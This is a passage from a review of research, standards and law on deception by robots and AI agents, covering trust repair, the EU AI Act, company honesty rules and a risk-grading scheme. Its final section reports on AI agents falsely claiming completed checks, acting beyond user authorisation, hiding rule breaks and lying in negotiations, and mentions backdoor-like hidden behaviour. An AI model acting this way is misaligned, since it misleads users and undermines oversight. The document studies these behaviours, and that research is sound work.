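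These percentages measure how well the lie worked before participants knew about it. They don't show whether participants would trust the robot after discovering the lie, because nobody drove with it again. The in-person sessions also had too few participants to rank the apologies. If the researchers divided the 20 participants evenly, only four people heard each response.

The online comparison is more informative because some of the responses differ in only one respect. Trust held up better when the robot gave a bare apology, saying only that it was sorry, than when it said nothing, so apologising seems to help. Trust held up less well after the basic apology, which also admits the lie, than after the bare one, so the admission seems to hurt. Rogers explains that people assume false information from a robot is a system error, and the bare apology leaves this assumption in place. Among participants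 whose robot admitted the lie, explaining why it lied worked best.

This is compatible with experiments by the philosopher Markus Kneer, which found that people are as willing to call a robot's lie a lie as a human's, and blame the robot to the same extent. People can recognise a lie when they know that the robot said something it had represented as false. A driver who finds an empty road doesn't know what the robot's sensors showed. Because sensors sometimes fail, the driver may assume that the robot is broken, even if they accept that robots can lie.

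The review classes the emotional apology as a deception in its own right, because a robot that says it is sorry from the bottom of its heart is pretending to have feelings in order to excuse an earlier false statement.

### Incompetence, dishonesty and the wrong button

*Trust repair* is the usual name for attempts to restore trust after a violation. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the common verbal strategies, and describes their results with robots as mixed. One reason is that the same words can have different effects depending on what people think went wrong.

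Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, draw on psychological research into how people judge competence and integrity. People give more weight to successes when judging competence and to failures when judging integrity. Someone who solves a very hard problem must be good at mathematics, even if she sometimes adds up wrongly, but telling the truth is weak evidence of honesty because dishonest people also do it most of the time. Admitting a blunder therefore does limited harm, and the apology can count in the speaker's favor. Admitting a lie confirms the most damaging thing the listener could have learned, whereas a denial leaves room for doubt.

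A 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues fits this account. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant who had been accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. They trusted him more if he apologised than if he denied it when the accusation was that he hadn't known the rules, but trusted him more if he denied it when the accusation was that he had done it on purpose.

Sebo and colleagues tried the same comparison with a robot and 82 participants, whose average age was 21. Each participant played ten one-minute rounds of an asteroid-shooting game on a tablet against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the participant's spaceship. During the round it used the power-up anyway, freezing the ship for 15 seconds. It then either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round it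 either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

Participants later received power-ups of their own. They could blast every asteroid on the screen, which earned them 90 points on average, or freeze Echo, which earned them 58. Participants who froze the robot usually gave up points to get back at it.

| Echo's reaction | What it said afterwards | Share who froze Echo at the first chance | Trust in Echo (1–7) | Agreement that Echo lied (1–7) |
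|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 14% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 29% | 2.7 | About 5.7 |
| Celebration | Apology | 30% | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Celebration | Denial | 60% | About 3.2 | 5.1 |

Sebo and colleagues don't state the two averages marked "about", but they follow from other figures in the paper. The clearest result is that an apology worked better than a denial when the robot seemed to have blundered. When the robot had celebrated, the denial scored slightly higher on the questionnaire, as it had for the accountant, but the difference was not statistically significant. The denial also did badly at the time, as 60% of those participants retaliated immediately. The researchers suggest that participants froze Echo as a gut reaction and judged it more calmly in the questionnaire. By the participants' next power-up, the difference in retaliation between blundering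 and celebrating robots had disappeared.

Twenty participants felt that they had also promised not to freeze Echo. Although Echo broke its promise, 90% of them never froze it, compared with 52% of the others, and they trusted it more at the end. They may simply have been trusting people. If so, the people most willing to deal honestly with a robot are also the easiest for it to deceive again.

The researchers had programmed Echo to break its promise in every condition, so its excuse that it had hit the wrong button was false. Yet people trusted the robot most when it gave this excuse. They were surest that it had lied to them when it celebrated and apologised, even though it truthfully admitted that it had promised not to freeze them and then had frozen them.

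Rogers and colleagues' bare apology worked in much the same way. In both experiments, trust held up best when the robot let people believe it had made a mistake. A company that tested responses and kept whichever scored highest on a trust questionnaire could easily end up with a robot that passes off its lies as mistakes, even if nobody there intended this.

Sebo and colleagues warn against this. In the earlier research on people, a denial that later turned out to be false left the speaker less trusted than an apology would have. A false excuse could fail in the same way, and a robot's excuses may be easier to check than a person's if its software records why it acted.

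Later work gives little support to denial as a way to repair trust. *Would You Trust Me Now*, by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Violations of integrity damaged moral trust more, while violations of competence affected trust in the robot's performance. After both kinds of violation, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which surveys the research on repair, reports that denial can be worse than not attempting repair.

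### What an admission is for

According to *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), an apology can comfort the person wronged, show that the offender accepts the rule it broke, and tell the person what happened and what to expect next. The paper identifies twelve components of an apology and illustrates some of them with a waiter who spills coffee over a customer's book. He might say sorry, admit that he was looking at his phone, promise to put it away, offer to replace the book, and then do what he promised.

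The bare apology in the driving experiment has only one of them, the word "sorry". It may soothe the driver, but it doesn't help her decide whether to believe the next police warning. The explanatory apology does, because it reveals that the robot will invent things when it thinks she is driving dangerously. If she trusts the robot less after hearing this, the apology has succeeded, but a comparison based only on how much trust each response preserves would count it as a failure.

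Words are also a particularly poor remedy for a lie. When a robot promises not to repeat an honest mistake, the listener has no special reason to doubt its sincerity, but after a lie she does. Something she can check would be better, such as a setting that stops the robot from inventing warnings, or a log of what its sensors detected.

Trust is harder to repair when a robot violates it repeatedly. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which a robot violated trust several times, and no repair strategy restored trust to its original level. *WSM-Aware HRI* adds that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as violations accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than simpler strategies do. Much of this research concerns mistakes, so it may understate the problem for lies, because a robot that promises to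 stop lying and then lies again has also made the promise itself a lie.

### Robots that give themselves away

A designer could make a robot's deception easier to notice at the time, instead of repairing trust afterwards. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025) propose that social robots should leak cues when they deceive. The robot would imitate how people sometimes unintentionally give themselves away through what they say, how they sound or how they move. The idea is still a proposal, without results. The researchers plan to test it in a low-risk setting, a problem-solving game with students, and to measure whether the cues change how human, intentional, engaging and trustworthy the robot seems.

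Some evidence suggests that people notice small signs of insincerity in a robot. In a 2014 study by Birgit Endrass and colleagues, 96 people rated a robot's lopsided smiles as less happy than its symmetrical ones, whatever its eyes were doing. But rating a smile as less happy is very different from concluding that the robot has just said something false.

A blush is informative because the person blushing can't easily stop it, but a robot's cue would be there only because a designer added it, and the designer could remove it. If the cue accompanied every lie and everyone knew what it meant, the lies would fail. That could suit a game in which spotting lies is part of the fun, but the cue would be useless in a rescue robot meant to convince an injured woman that her leg is fine.

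A cue such as fidgeting could do harm if it accompanied only some lies, because people who had learned to watch for it would take its absence as a sign of honesty. A company could then have its robot show the cue when telling trivial lies but not when lying to sell something. Esposito and colleagues acknowledge in their review that understanding how people detect deception could also help designers make it subtler. A rule would therefore need to require the robot to show the cue every time it lies, and somebody outside the company would need to check that it does. A light that came on whenever the robot said something it represented as false would serve the same purpose without appearing involuntary.

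### Robots that improvise

Leaked cues and planned apologies both work only if the robot's software can detect when the robot is deceiving somebody. This was easy in the experiments so far, because the researchers had written the lie. A robot that runs on a language model generates its answers during the conversation, so nobody has identified the deceptive ones in advance.

*See You Later, Alligator* (2025) describes a robot of this kind that made small talk with people while working with them. One participant asked whether it was the robot she had seen while walking past another building. It replied, "Yes, that's likely me," a false answer that nobody had scripted. Another participant told the robot about some lost holiday photographs and thought its reply showed empathy. The researchers advise others running such studies to seek ethical approval for possible deception, and to warn participants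 beforehand or at least debrief them thoroughly, explaining that what the robot said may not be accurate.

They were not studying trust after discovery, but the exchange shows why it will be harder to study with such robots. An apology has to describe either a mistake or a lie, and it is unclear which this was. The false statement looks most like bullshitting in Bridewell and Isaac's sense. If the manufacturer can't tell why its robot said something false, it can't program the robot to explain the statement honestly.

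People may also fail to discover such deceptions without help. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants messaged two partners for seven days, one human and one language model, and reported more trust in the language model. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of 22 people correctly identified which, but only in hindsight. The study used text chat, not a robot, and shows how trust grew over a week rather than how far it fell after the reveal. It suggests that people can have evidence of a deception but not use it until someone tells them there is something to find.

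Two other studies replace the deceived person with a second language model. In *LH-Deception* (2025), models that deceived more often over 14 tasks earned less trust from a simulated supervisor. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), simulated customers who started with more trust lost more of it. The researchers in the second study warn that their results are not estimates of how human trust changes. Simulations like these are cheap and can run for any length of time, so they are useful for choosing what to test on people, but they can't replace studies with human participants.

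### Lost trust and well-judged trust

Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence in their review as low to moderate. Many of the studies took place at universities, with participants who were probably more used to technology than most people. The experiments on discovering deception mostly lasted a single session, so they show people's first reactions but not what happens when someone has to live with the robot afterwards. Rogers (2024) has since begun to address this gap in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You*, which looks at how people interact with deceptive agents over time.

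Low stakes are harder to avoid, since no ethics board would let a robot lie to somebody who was really driving a dying friend to hospital. They could bias the results in either direction. With real stakes, people might forgive the robot less if its lie had put them in danger, or more if it had saved them. They might also trust the robot less in real life because they wouldn't know, as laboratory participants do, that somebody has checked it and that nothing very bad will happen, whatever it says.

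The studies also use "trust" to mean different things. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2024) describe a framework with three bases of trust: reliability (someone keeps their commitments), emotional trust (they won't hurt you), and honesty. The memory game measured trust in the robot's reliability and abilities, while Wijnen's tokens measured whether people expected fair treatment. A lie might damage one kind of trust and not the others, so two experiments that disagree about whether deception reduces trust may both be right.

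Most of this research treats a fall in trust as damage and a recovery as success, which is correct only if people trusted the robot the right amount to begin with. As Harland and colleagues explain, too little trust keeps people from using a system that would help them, while too much leads them to rely on it when they shouldn't. *Overtrusting robots*, which grew out of a 2020 workshop, finds that researchers still lack a shared framework for studying overtrust. The drivers in Rogers's simulation may have overtrusted the robot. Those who obeyed the false warning in person often said they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did. It didn't, so a driver who trusted it less after finding this out had corrected a mistaken belief.

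Suppose the robot in the car invents police to slow people down but is always truthful about fuel and directions. After the hospital trip, one driver stops believing anything it says. Another doubts its police warnings but still trusts what it says about fuel. A third accepts the bare apology, blames the false warning on a faulty sensor, and believes the robot as much as before. On a general trust questionnaire, the third driver would score highest, the second in the middle, and the first lowest. These scores would not show that only the second driver had judged the robot correctly.

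An experiment could measure which of the robot's statements people act on after each kind of apology. Researchers would need to bring the same people back for several more drives with a robot that only sometimes told the truth about the police but was always accurate about everything else. An apology that admitted the lie might well score lower than the others on the questionnaire but do best on this test, because it is the only kind that tells the driver which warnings to doubt.

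## Rules on deception in standards, law and company policy

The company that builds a robot for a car still mostly decides whether it may falsely report a police patrol. British and European Union standards and laws for robots and AI do not forbid deception as such. Most apply only when something else is also wrong, for instance when the deception exploits a vulnerable person or leads to serious harm. AI companies have published stricter rules for their own models, and Starace and colleagues have proposed rules for experiments on deception.

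### A right to lift the curtain

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to draft rules for robotics. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints their five rules. These address the people who design, sell and use robots, because the group regarded robots as tools and held humans responsible for what robots do. The group did not intend the rules as "hard-and-fast laws".

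The group wrote the fourth rule, on deception, in two versions. Under the formal version, designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The plain version only forbids using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. If a robot were designed to lie to a confused man about his bank balance so that its maker could take his money, it would break the formal version. It might not break the plain one, because it could lie without feigning emotion.

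The group was thinking of robot toys and companions. Once an owner is attached to a toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires that cost money to satisfy. But the group accepted that a robot may sometimes give the impression of real intelligence, as long as people have a way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. Boden and colleagues suggest either a visible bar code or a public register of what each robot does.

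A register would help a parent buying a toy, but it would not help the woman with dementia who tried to check a robot's nappy, even though the rule is meant to protect users like her.

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021), in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots*, object that the rule doesn't define deceptive behaviour or say who decides which users are vulnerable. They would protect every user. They also show how a message can mislead people it was never meant for. When the makers of Jibo, a social robot, were about to switch off its servers, the robot told its owners that its time with them had been a pleasure. The owners knew that the developers had written this goodbye, but many other people saw it in videos on social media, without that background.

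The proposal to protect everyone seems right, because exploiting someone is wrong however capable they are. The paper's proposal that robots should give useful information and no personal opinions goes too far. It would rule out a robot that played a character at people's request.

### Deception as a hazard

The principles contributed to BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016. According to *Pflegeroboter*, a book on care robots, the first edition counts deception as an ethical harm in itself, alongside stress, humiliation and addiction, and lists both intentional and unintentional deception among the issues a designer should consider. For each hazard, the guide sets out the risk, a way to reduce it and a way to check that this works.

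BS 8611 covers more kinds of deception than any of the other rules discussed here. A designer would have to consider false beliefs that nobody intended, such as the belief that a doll is a real baby. The rescue robot's lie to the trapped woman would also count as a hazard, despite its purpose. But BS 8611 is only guidance, so a manufacturer can record that its robot deceives people, decide that the benefits justify the deception, and proceed. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), updates the guide to help users identify ethical risks.

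IEEE 7001, an international engineering standard from 2021, measures transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which grades a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Only honest information counts towards a grade. To reach level 1 for bystanders, a machine must be unlikely to be mistaken for anything else and must identify itself at the start of an interaction.

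The levels for accident investigators would help expose a lie like the false police warning. At level 2, the robot keeps a log of its sensor inputs, which would show that it had detected no police. At level 4, it also logs the reasons for its main decisions. The driver might not see either log, but a robot at level 3 for users must explain its last action when asked "why did you just do that?"

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a manual is enough to reach that level for users. A robot with a good manual could therefore comply even if it regularly lied to its patients. Winfield and colleagues say that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and want makers to report the level for every group.

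Their own example shows another limit. RoboTED is an imaginary talking teddy bear, and one of its hazards is that a child may come to believe it cares about them. The bear announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes, and the manual warns parents about the risk. Both measures are honest, but a child who knows the bear is a robot can still believe that it loves them.

### The three parts of the European ban

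The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Article 5 bans the sale and use of AI systems that deceive people, but only if three conditions hold:

1. The system uses a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
2. The technique materially distorts someone's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
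3. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The rescue robot meets the first two conditions when it gets the woman to stay still by telling her that her leg is only scratched. It doesn't meet the third, because staying still protects her. A companion robot that pretends to be ill until its owner buys an upgrade also meets the first two. Whether it meets the third may depend on how much the owner spends, since losing ten euros does less harm than losing her savings.

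The false police warning is harder to judge. Slower driving is usually safer, but not for a passenger who urgently needs a hospital, and the Act also covers harm to other people. If a real robot told this lie and knew about the passenger, it might be illegal.

Whether Article 5 prohibits a deception therefore depends mostly on the harm condition. Starace and colleagues write in their abstract that the Act prohibits deploying "deceptive AI systems", but most of the deceptions in robot experiments would be legal under Article 5 because nobody suffers significant harm. A high threshold is reasonable for a law whose fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its weakness is that a company could stay below it by causing a small loss to each of a million customers. The Act does mention harm to groups, which might allow a regulator to add the losses together.

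The word "purposefully" also causes difficulty because it suggests that somebody must mean to deceive. Yet the distortion can be either the aim of the technique or only its effect, and according to the Act's preamble, nobody has to intend the harm. A product that learned to mislead people, as Floreano and colleagues' robots learned to mislead each other, might cause a prohibited effect without anyone having chosen a deceptive technique.

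A separate ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require deception, but it has the same conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm. It resembles the British rule on vulnerable users.

### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not anyone is harmed. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. People must have this information in a clear and accessible form by the first interaction at the latest. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 give humanoid robots and companion devices as examples of such systems, along with chatbots.

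A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they were dealing with an AI. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes this exception as limited. It may be obvious to a visitor that a robot seal with a charging cable is an AI, but not to a resident with dementia. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take account of age and disability when they design a system for such people. A notice might still fail, because the resident may forget it within hours of reading it.

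The Commission's press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), presents the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. The notice that a user is dealing with an AI corrects only the false belief that the speaker is human. A robot can introduce itself as a machine and then tell its owner that it misses her, or that her dead husband is still alive. Article 50 also requires a care home to tell residents if its robot reads their emotions from their faces or voices, which covers one kind of hidden-state deception. It has no general rule against a robot that looks away while it records, so the owner would have to rely mainly on data protection law.

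### Exemptions and dates

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover an army's decoy robots, which are governed by the law of war. The Act would apply if a company sold the same robots to guard warehouses.

The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. Starace and colleagues add that the Commission's guidelines place systems built only to study deceptive stimuli outside the Act. A university can therefore build a robot that lies for an experiment, subject to its ethics board. The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tested a deceptive companion robot in customers' homes could not rely on it.

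The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its duties, but not the main rules on deception. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the amended timetable. The ban on harmful deceptive techniques has applied since 2 February 2025, and the duty to disclose an AI since 2 August 2026. Two new bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The postponed duties, which concern high-risk systems, now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

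### What AI companies ask of their own models

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI has published several versions of its Model Spec. Both have honesty rules that cover small lies as well as harmful ones. The table compares the constitution with the 2025 Model Spec.

| Conduct | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
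|---|---|---|
| White lies | Not allowed | Not allowed by default, since they are deliberate falsehoods |
| Role play | Allowed, because the rule covers only sincere assertions | Allowed on request, including pretending to be human |
| Withholding information | Allowed for good reason, but not in order to create a false impression | Allowed for good reason, but not if it would materially mislead the user |
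| Bluffing for a user | Not allowed if it deceives the other party | Not directly covered, because the rule protects the user |

The constitution also forbids paltering, which means misleading people with technically true statements. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and phrase bad news kindly. Under these rules, a care robot could not tell the man with dementia that his mother will come tomorrow, but it could ask him what she was like. Isaac and Bridewell would probably consider such a robot socially handicapped.

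The two documents differ most over people outside the conversation. Suppose a user asks an AI to negotiate the price of a used car and tells it she can pay up to €9,000. Under Anthropic's rule, the AI can keep her limit secret but can't claim it is €8,000. OpenAI's rule on lying would not by itself forbid this lie, though the Model Spec's other rules would forbid fraud.

Anthropic's rule could put the user at a disadvantage against a seller who bluffs. The AI can offset some of this disadvantage by declining to answer questions about her budget, if it does so consistently. A seller might ask, "Is €8,000 the most she can pay?" If the AI answers when the truth is yes and declines when it is no, the seller can infer from a refusal that the user can pay more. The AI therefore has to decline every such question, even when an honest answer would help her.

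Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to *THE Journal*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Misleading supervisors to finish a task would go against that ranking, but the ranking does not settle whether a model may tell white lies, play a character, withhold information or bluff for a user. At the time, Microsoft had not used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

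All three companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. The rules describe intended behaviour, and current models still deceive people in some tests. The rules are useful to outsiders mainly as a public standard for judging the models.

### Grading experiments by risk

Because the AI Act does not cover research, Starace and colleagues propose a voluntary system for grading deception research, called Deception Research Levels (DRL). They modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Laboratories handle a virus according to what it can do, regardless of why scientists are studying it, and Starace and colleagues would treat deceptive algorithms the same way.

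An evaluator first checks that the system meets Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, then scores it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: the number of ethical principles that misuse would compromise, the severity of the possible harm, how hard the harm would be to reverse, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The principles come from the AI4People framework and are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it.

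The highest of the five scores decides the level. Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | Possible harm | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DRL-1 | Inconvenience, corrected at once | Ethics approval, consent where people take part, documentation, disclosure |
| DRL-2 | Recoverable harm in a limited setting | Restricted code with access logs, no detailed recipe in publications, a discussion of possible misuse |
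| DRL-3 | Significant or lasting harm | Methods to detect and counter the deception, a named person in charge, automatic shutdown, outside review before publication |
| DRL-4 | Irreversible or spreading harm | Vetted staff, notice to a government body, an independent security audit, restricted publication |

Starace and colleagues applied the system to eight published studies, none of which involved a robot. They rated a program that bluffs at liar's poker as DRL-1. They rated Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, as DRL-2. Cicero had played against 82 people without telling them it was an AI, and it filtered out messages that would have revealed its hostile plans. They gave a DRL-3 rating to an experiment that trained language models to hide harmful behaviour, which standard safety training then failed to remove.

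Shim and Arkin's study, in which a robot gave older adults false praise, is a good test case. It fits the definition because the robot reacted as if an answer were right after its software had registered it as wrong. These scores follow the published criteria, though another evaluator might disagree with some of them.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principles compromised | 2 | People can't judge their own performance, which affects autonomy and explicability |
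| Severity | 2 | A patient might overestimate her memory for a while |
| Reversibility | 2 | Telling her the truth would correct the belief, but only later |
| Scale | 1 | One robot deceives one person at a time |
| Vulnerability | 3 | The framework names elderly people as a group that may be less able to protect themselves |

The highest score is 3, so the experiment is DRL-3. A small robot that gave occasional false praise would therefore need the same safeguards as a language model with hidden harmful behaviour, and stricter ones than Cicero would need. Some of these would be easy to provide. For example, the researchers could detect the deception by comparing the robot's record of each answer with its reaction. But registration, automatic shutdown and outside review seem excessive for a memory quiz.

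One evaluator could avoid this result by scoring vulnerability at 2, on the grounds that the participants were not especially frail. Another could score scale at 3 by imagining a company installing the same software in thousands of care homes. Both would be following the instructions, because evaluators must consider what might happen if someone misused the research, but the framework doesn't specify which misuses are realistic enough to count. This is a more serious problem than the complaint that the system ignores good intentions. Starace and colleagues fairly answer that complaint by noting that anyone can use a published method, whatever its inventors intended.

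Setting the level by the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on all five dimensions, and an evaluator has a one-in-five chance of scoring each dimension too high. If the errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them raises the level. The level comes out too low only if the evaluator underrates all five dimensions.

Starace and colleagues chose the rule because an average could hide one severe risk, and they accept that it may place some research at too high a level. They acknowledge that they did all the scoring themselves and that other evaluators might reach different results. For borderline cases, they suggest asking whether the deception would work outside the laboratory. False praise clearly would work there, so the question doesn't help here. Requiring evaluators to write down the specific misuse behind each score would help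 more, because a reviewer could then challenge an unlikely one before it determined the level.

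## Applying the frameworks to general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system, usually based on a large language model, that takes actions to carry out many kinds of tasks. Like the robot that improvised small talk, it can make false statements that nobody planned.

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose AI agent to buy her a second-hand electric bicycle. She will pay up to €900, and she wants the agent to check the frame number against a register of stolen bicycles first. The agent tells the seller that her limit is €700, and the seller agrees to that price. The register then fails to respond, so the agent never completes the check, but it tells the woman that it has, and she buys the bicycle.

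The false limit misleads the seller and saves the user money, while the false report misleads the user herself, who may now own a stolen bicycle. Many people who wouldn't mind the false limit would be furious about the false report, and a good framework should account for the difference.

### Five assumptions about robots

The frameworks for robots mostly share five assumptions, and the shopping agent puts all of them in doubt.

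| Assumption | A robot that fits it | The shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| A designer chose the deception | Shim and Arkin's robot, which gave false praise | Nobody programmed either false statement |
| The setting is narrow | Wagner and Arkin's hider, with three hiding places | The same model may also write code and answer medical questions |
| The deceiver knows the mark | The squirrel robot, which watches for one thief | The seller may be a person, a company or another agent |
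| The robot serves one principal | The robot in the overrun base | The user, the developer and the marketplace all have a claim on it |
| Discovery is likely | The car robot, whose lie about the police came out on arrival | The user may never learn that the check failed |

Danaher allowed that a robot might learn deceptive goals or owe loyalty to several users, and Floreano and colleagues' robots evolved their own false signal. Most of the frameworks treat such cases as unusual, but they may be normal for AI agents.

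### Deception that nobody chose

*AI Deception*, a survey from November 2025, attributes deception to three causes acting together: an incentive to deceive that the model acquires in training, the capability to deceive, and a trigger in the model's situation. The incentive can arise because the model imitates deceptive text, its developers rewarded the wrong thing, or it learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

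The agent could have learned to state a false limit by imitation, since people haggle in much of the text that models learn from. It could have learned to give a false report from badly chosen rewards, if whoever graded its work in training preferred reports that looked complete. In both cases the trigger would be that the listener can't check the claim, because the seller can't see the woman's instructions and the woman can't see the register.

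OpenAI found something like the false report in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had shown more deception than its predecessor in internal tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission.

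Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the same two reasons in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). She said the model fell short in keeping to what users had authorised and in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company considered the model's level of deception high.

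This deception could appear without anyone at OpenAI choosing it, but the company could test for it and decide not to sell the model. So developers can still be responsible when the first assumption fails. Esposito and colleagues hold developers responsible because they programmed the robot's deception. For AI agents, a better reason is that developers can test for deception before release, and a company that didn't test would be responsible for false reports it never intended.

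It is harder to say how much of this behaviour is strategic. Starace and colleagues describe experiments in which models from several companies deceived people. They say that nobody had trained the models to deceive and that no reward encouraged it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Lessons from a Chimp*. In one of the studies that Starace and colleagues rely on, the researchers had told models to achieve their goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, which strongly hinted that lying was acceptable.

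Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute compare such research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Nim once produced a string of 16 signs, which turned out to be little more than repeated demands for an orange. Summerfield's team wants researchers to rule out similarly mundane explanations before concluding that a model is scheming.

The agent may have made the false report simply because reports on shopping tasks usually end by saying that the checks are done. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same failed check with two different users, one who won't buy without the check and one who doesn't care. If the agent made false reports equally often to both, habit would be a better explanation than strategy. The answer would help a developer decide what to fix, though the woman's bicycle is unchecked whichever explanation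 is right.

Lies that look strategic can also fail this kind of test. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers that wanted large quantities sometimes pretended to want small ones. They did this at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, compared with 1.3% for the opposite lie, so the buyers mostly lied in the direction that helped them. But they told the helpful lie least when they were impatient, which is when game theory predicts they would tell it most.

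### How agents bargain

Current models make claims like the false limit without anyone telling them to. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a loaf of bread. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, set so that a deal was always possible. Both agents sent an offer and a message in each round, for up to six rounds. They traded at the midpoint of their offers as soon as the buyer's offer reached the seller's. The researchers ran 320 trials for each of five models and varied which side knew the other's limit.

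Another language model, which could see both limits, graded the agents' honesty about their own prices. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true statements, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 being fully helpful even at the agent's own expense. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models. The agents rarely lied outright and mostly misled the other side or withheld information.

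The grading may be harsh. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price", and people don't usually call shopkeepers dishonest for saying such things. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models tested. Still, every average was below 2, even in trials where neither side knew the other's limit, as in the shopping agent's case.

The negotiating agents did worse when they knew the other side's limit, whereas Wagner and Arkin's simulated hider escaped more often when it knew more about the seeker. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the available gain. When only the buyer knew them, the seller took between 62% and 68%. The better-informed agent tended to concede towards the other side's ambitious offers, so an agent can mislead the other side and still be bad at exploiting it.

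The researchers then trained agents to make more money. The agents struck better deals but became less honest, and when the researchers trained both sides together, the total gain fell below that of the untrained agents. This is a problem for any company that improves its shopping agent by rewarding it for savings. Adjusting a hide-and-seek robot changes how it plays the game, whereas the company would be adjusting a model that also reports to its user, so it would need to test whether the dishonesty had spread to those reports.

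Models differ a good deal in how often they lie. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on exercises from business-school negotiation courses and reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the rates for xAI's models were in the single or low double digits. These differences suggest that developers have more control over deception than *AI Deception* implies when it describes deception as inevitable once a capable system has an incentive and a trigger.

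### More than one principal

The shopping agent works for the woman, but a marketplace may run it, and another company built the model. These parties can want different things. If the marketplace takes a commission, it earns more when she pays €900 than when she pays €700. A rule that lets an agent deceive outsiders for its principal must therefore specify who the principal is. If the marketplace counts as a principal, the rule could allow the agent to tell the woman falsely that the seller refused to go below €900.

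An agent can also fail two principals at once. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an agent built from an official tutorial. When a tool returned something unexpected, the model broke an explicit rule in its instructions and hid this from the user, although it could have refused to continue. Neither the person who wrote the rule nor the user got what they wanted, and Danaher's question about whose motives the deception served has no obvious answer. The post covers a single set-up, so it is evidence that such failures can happen, but not of how often they do.

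### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Most experiments on trust start when people find out that a robot has lied. With an AI agent, people may never find out. The woman reads a sentence saying that the agent did the check, and she has no reason to doubt it unless the police turn up.

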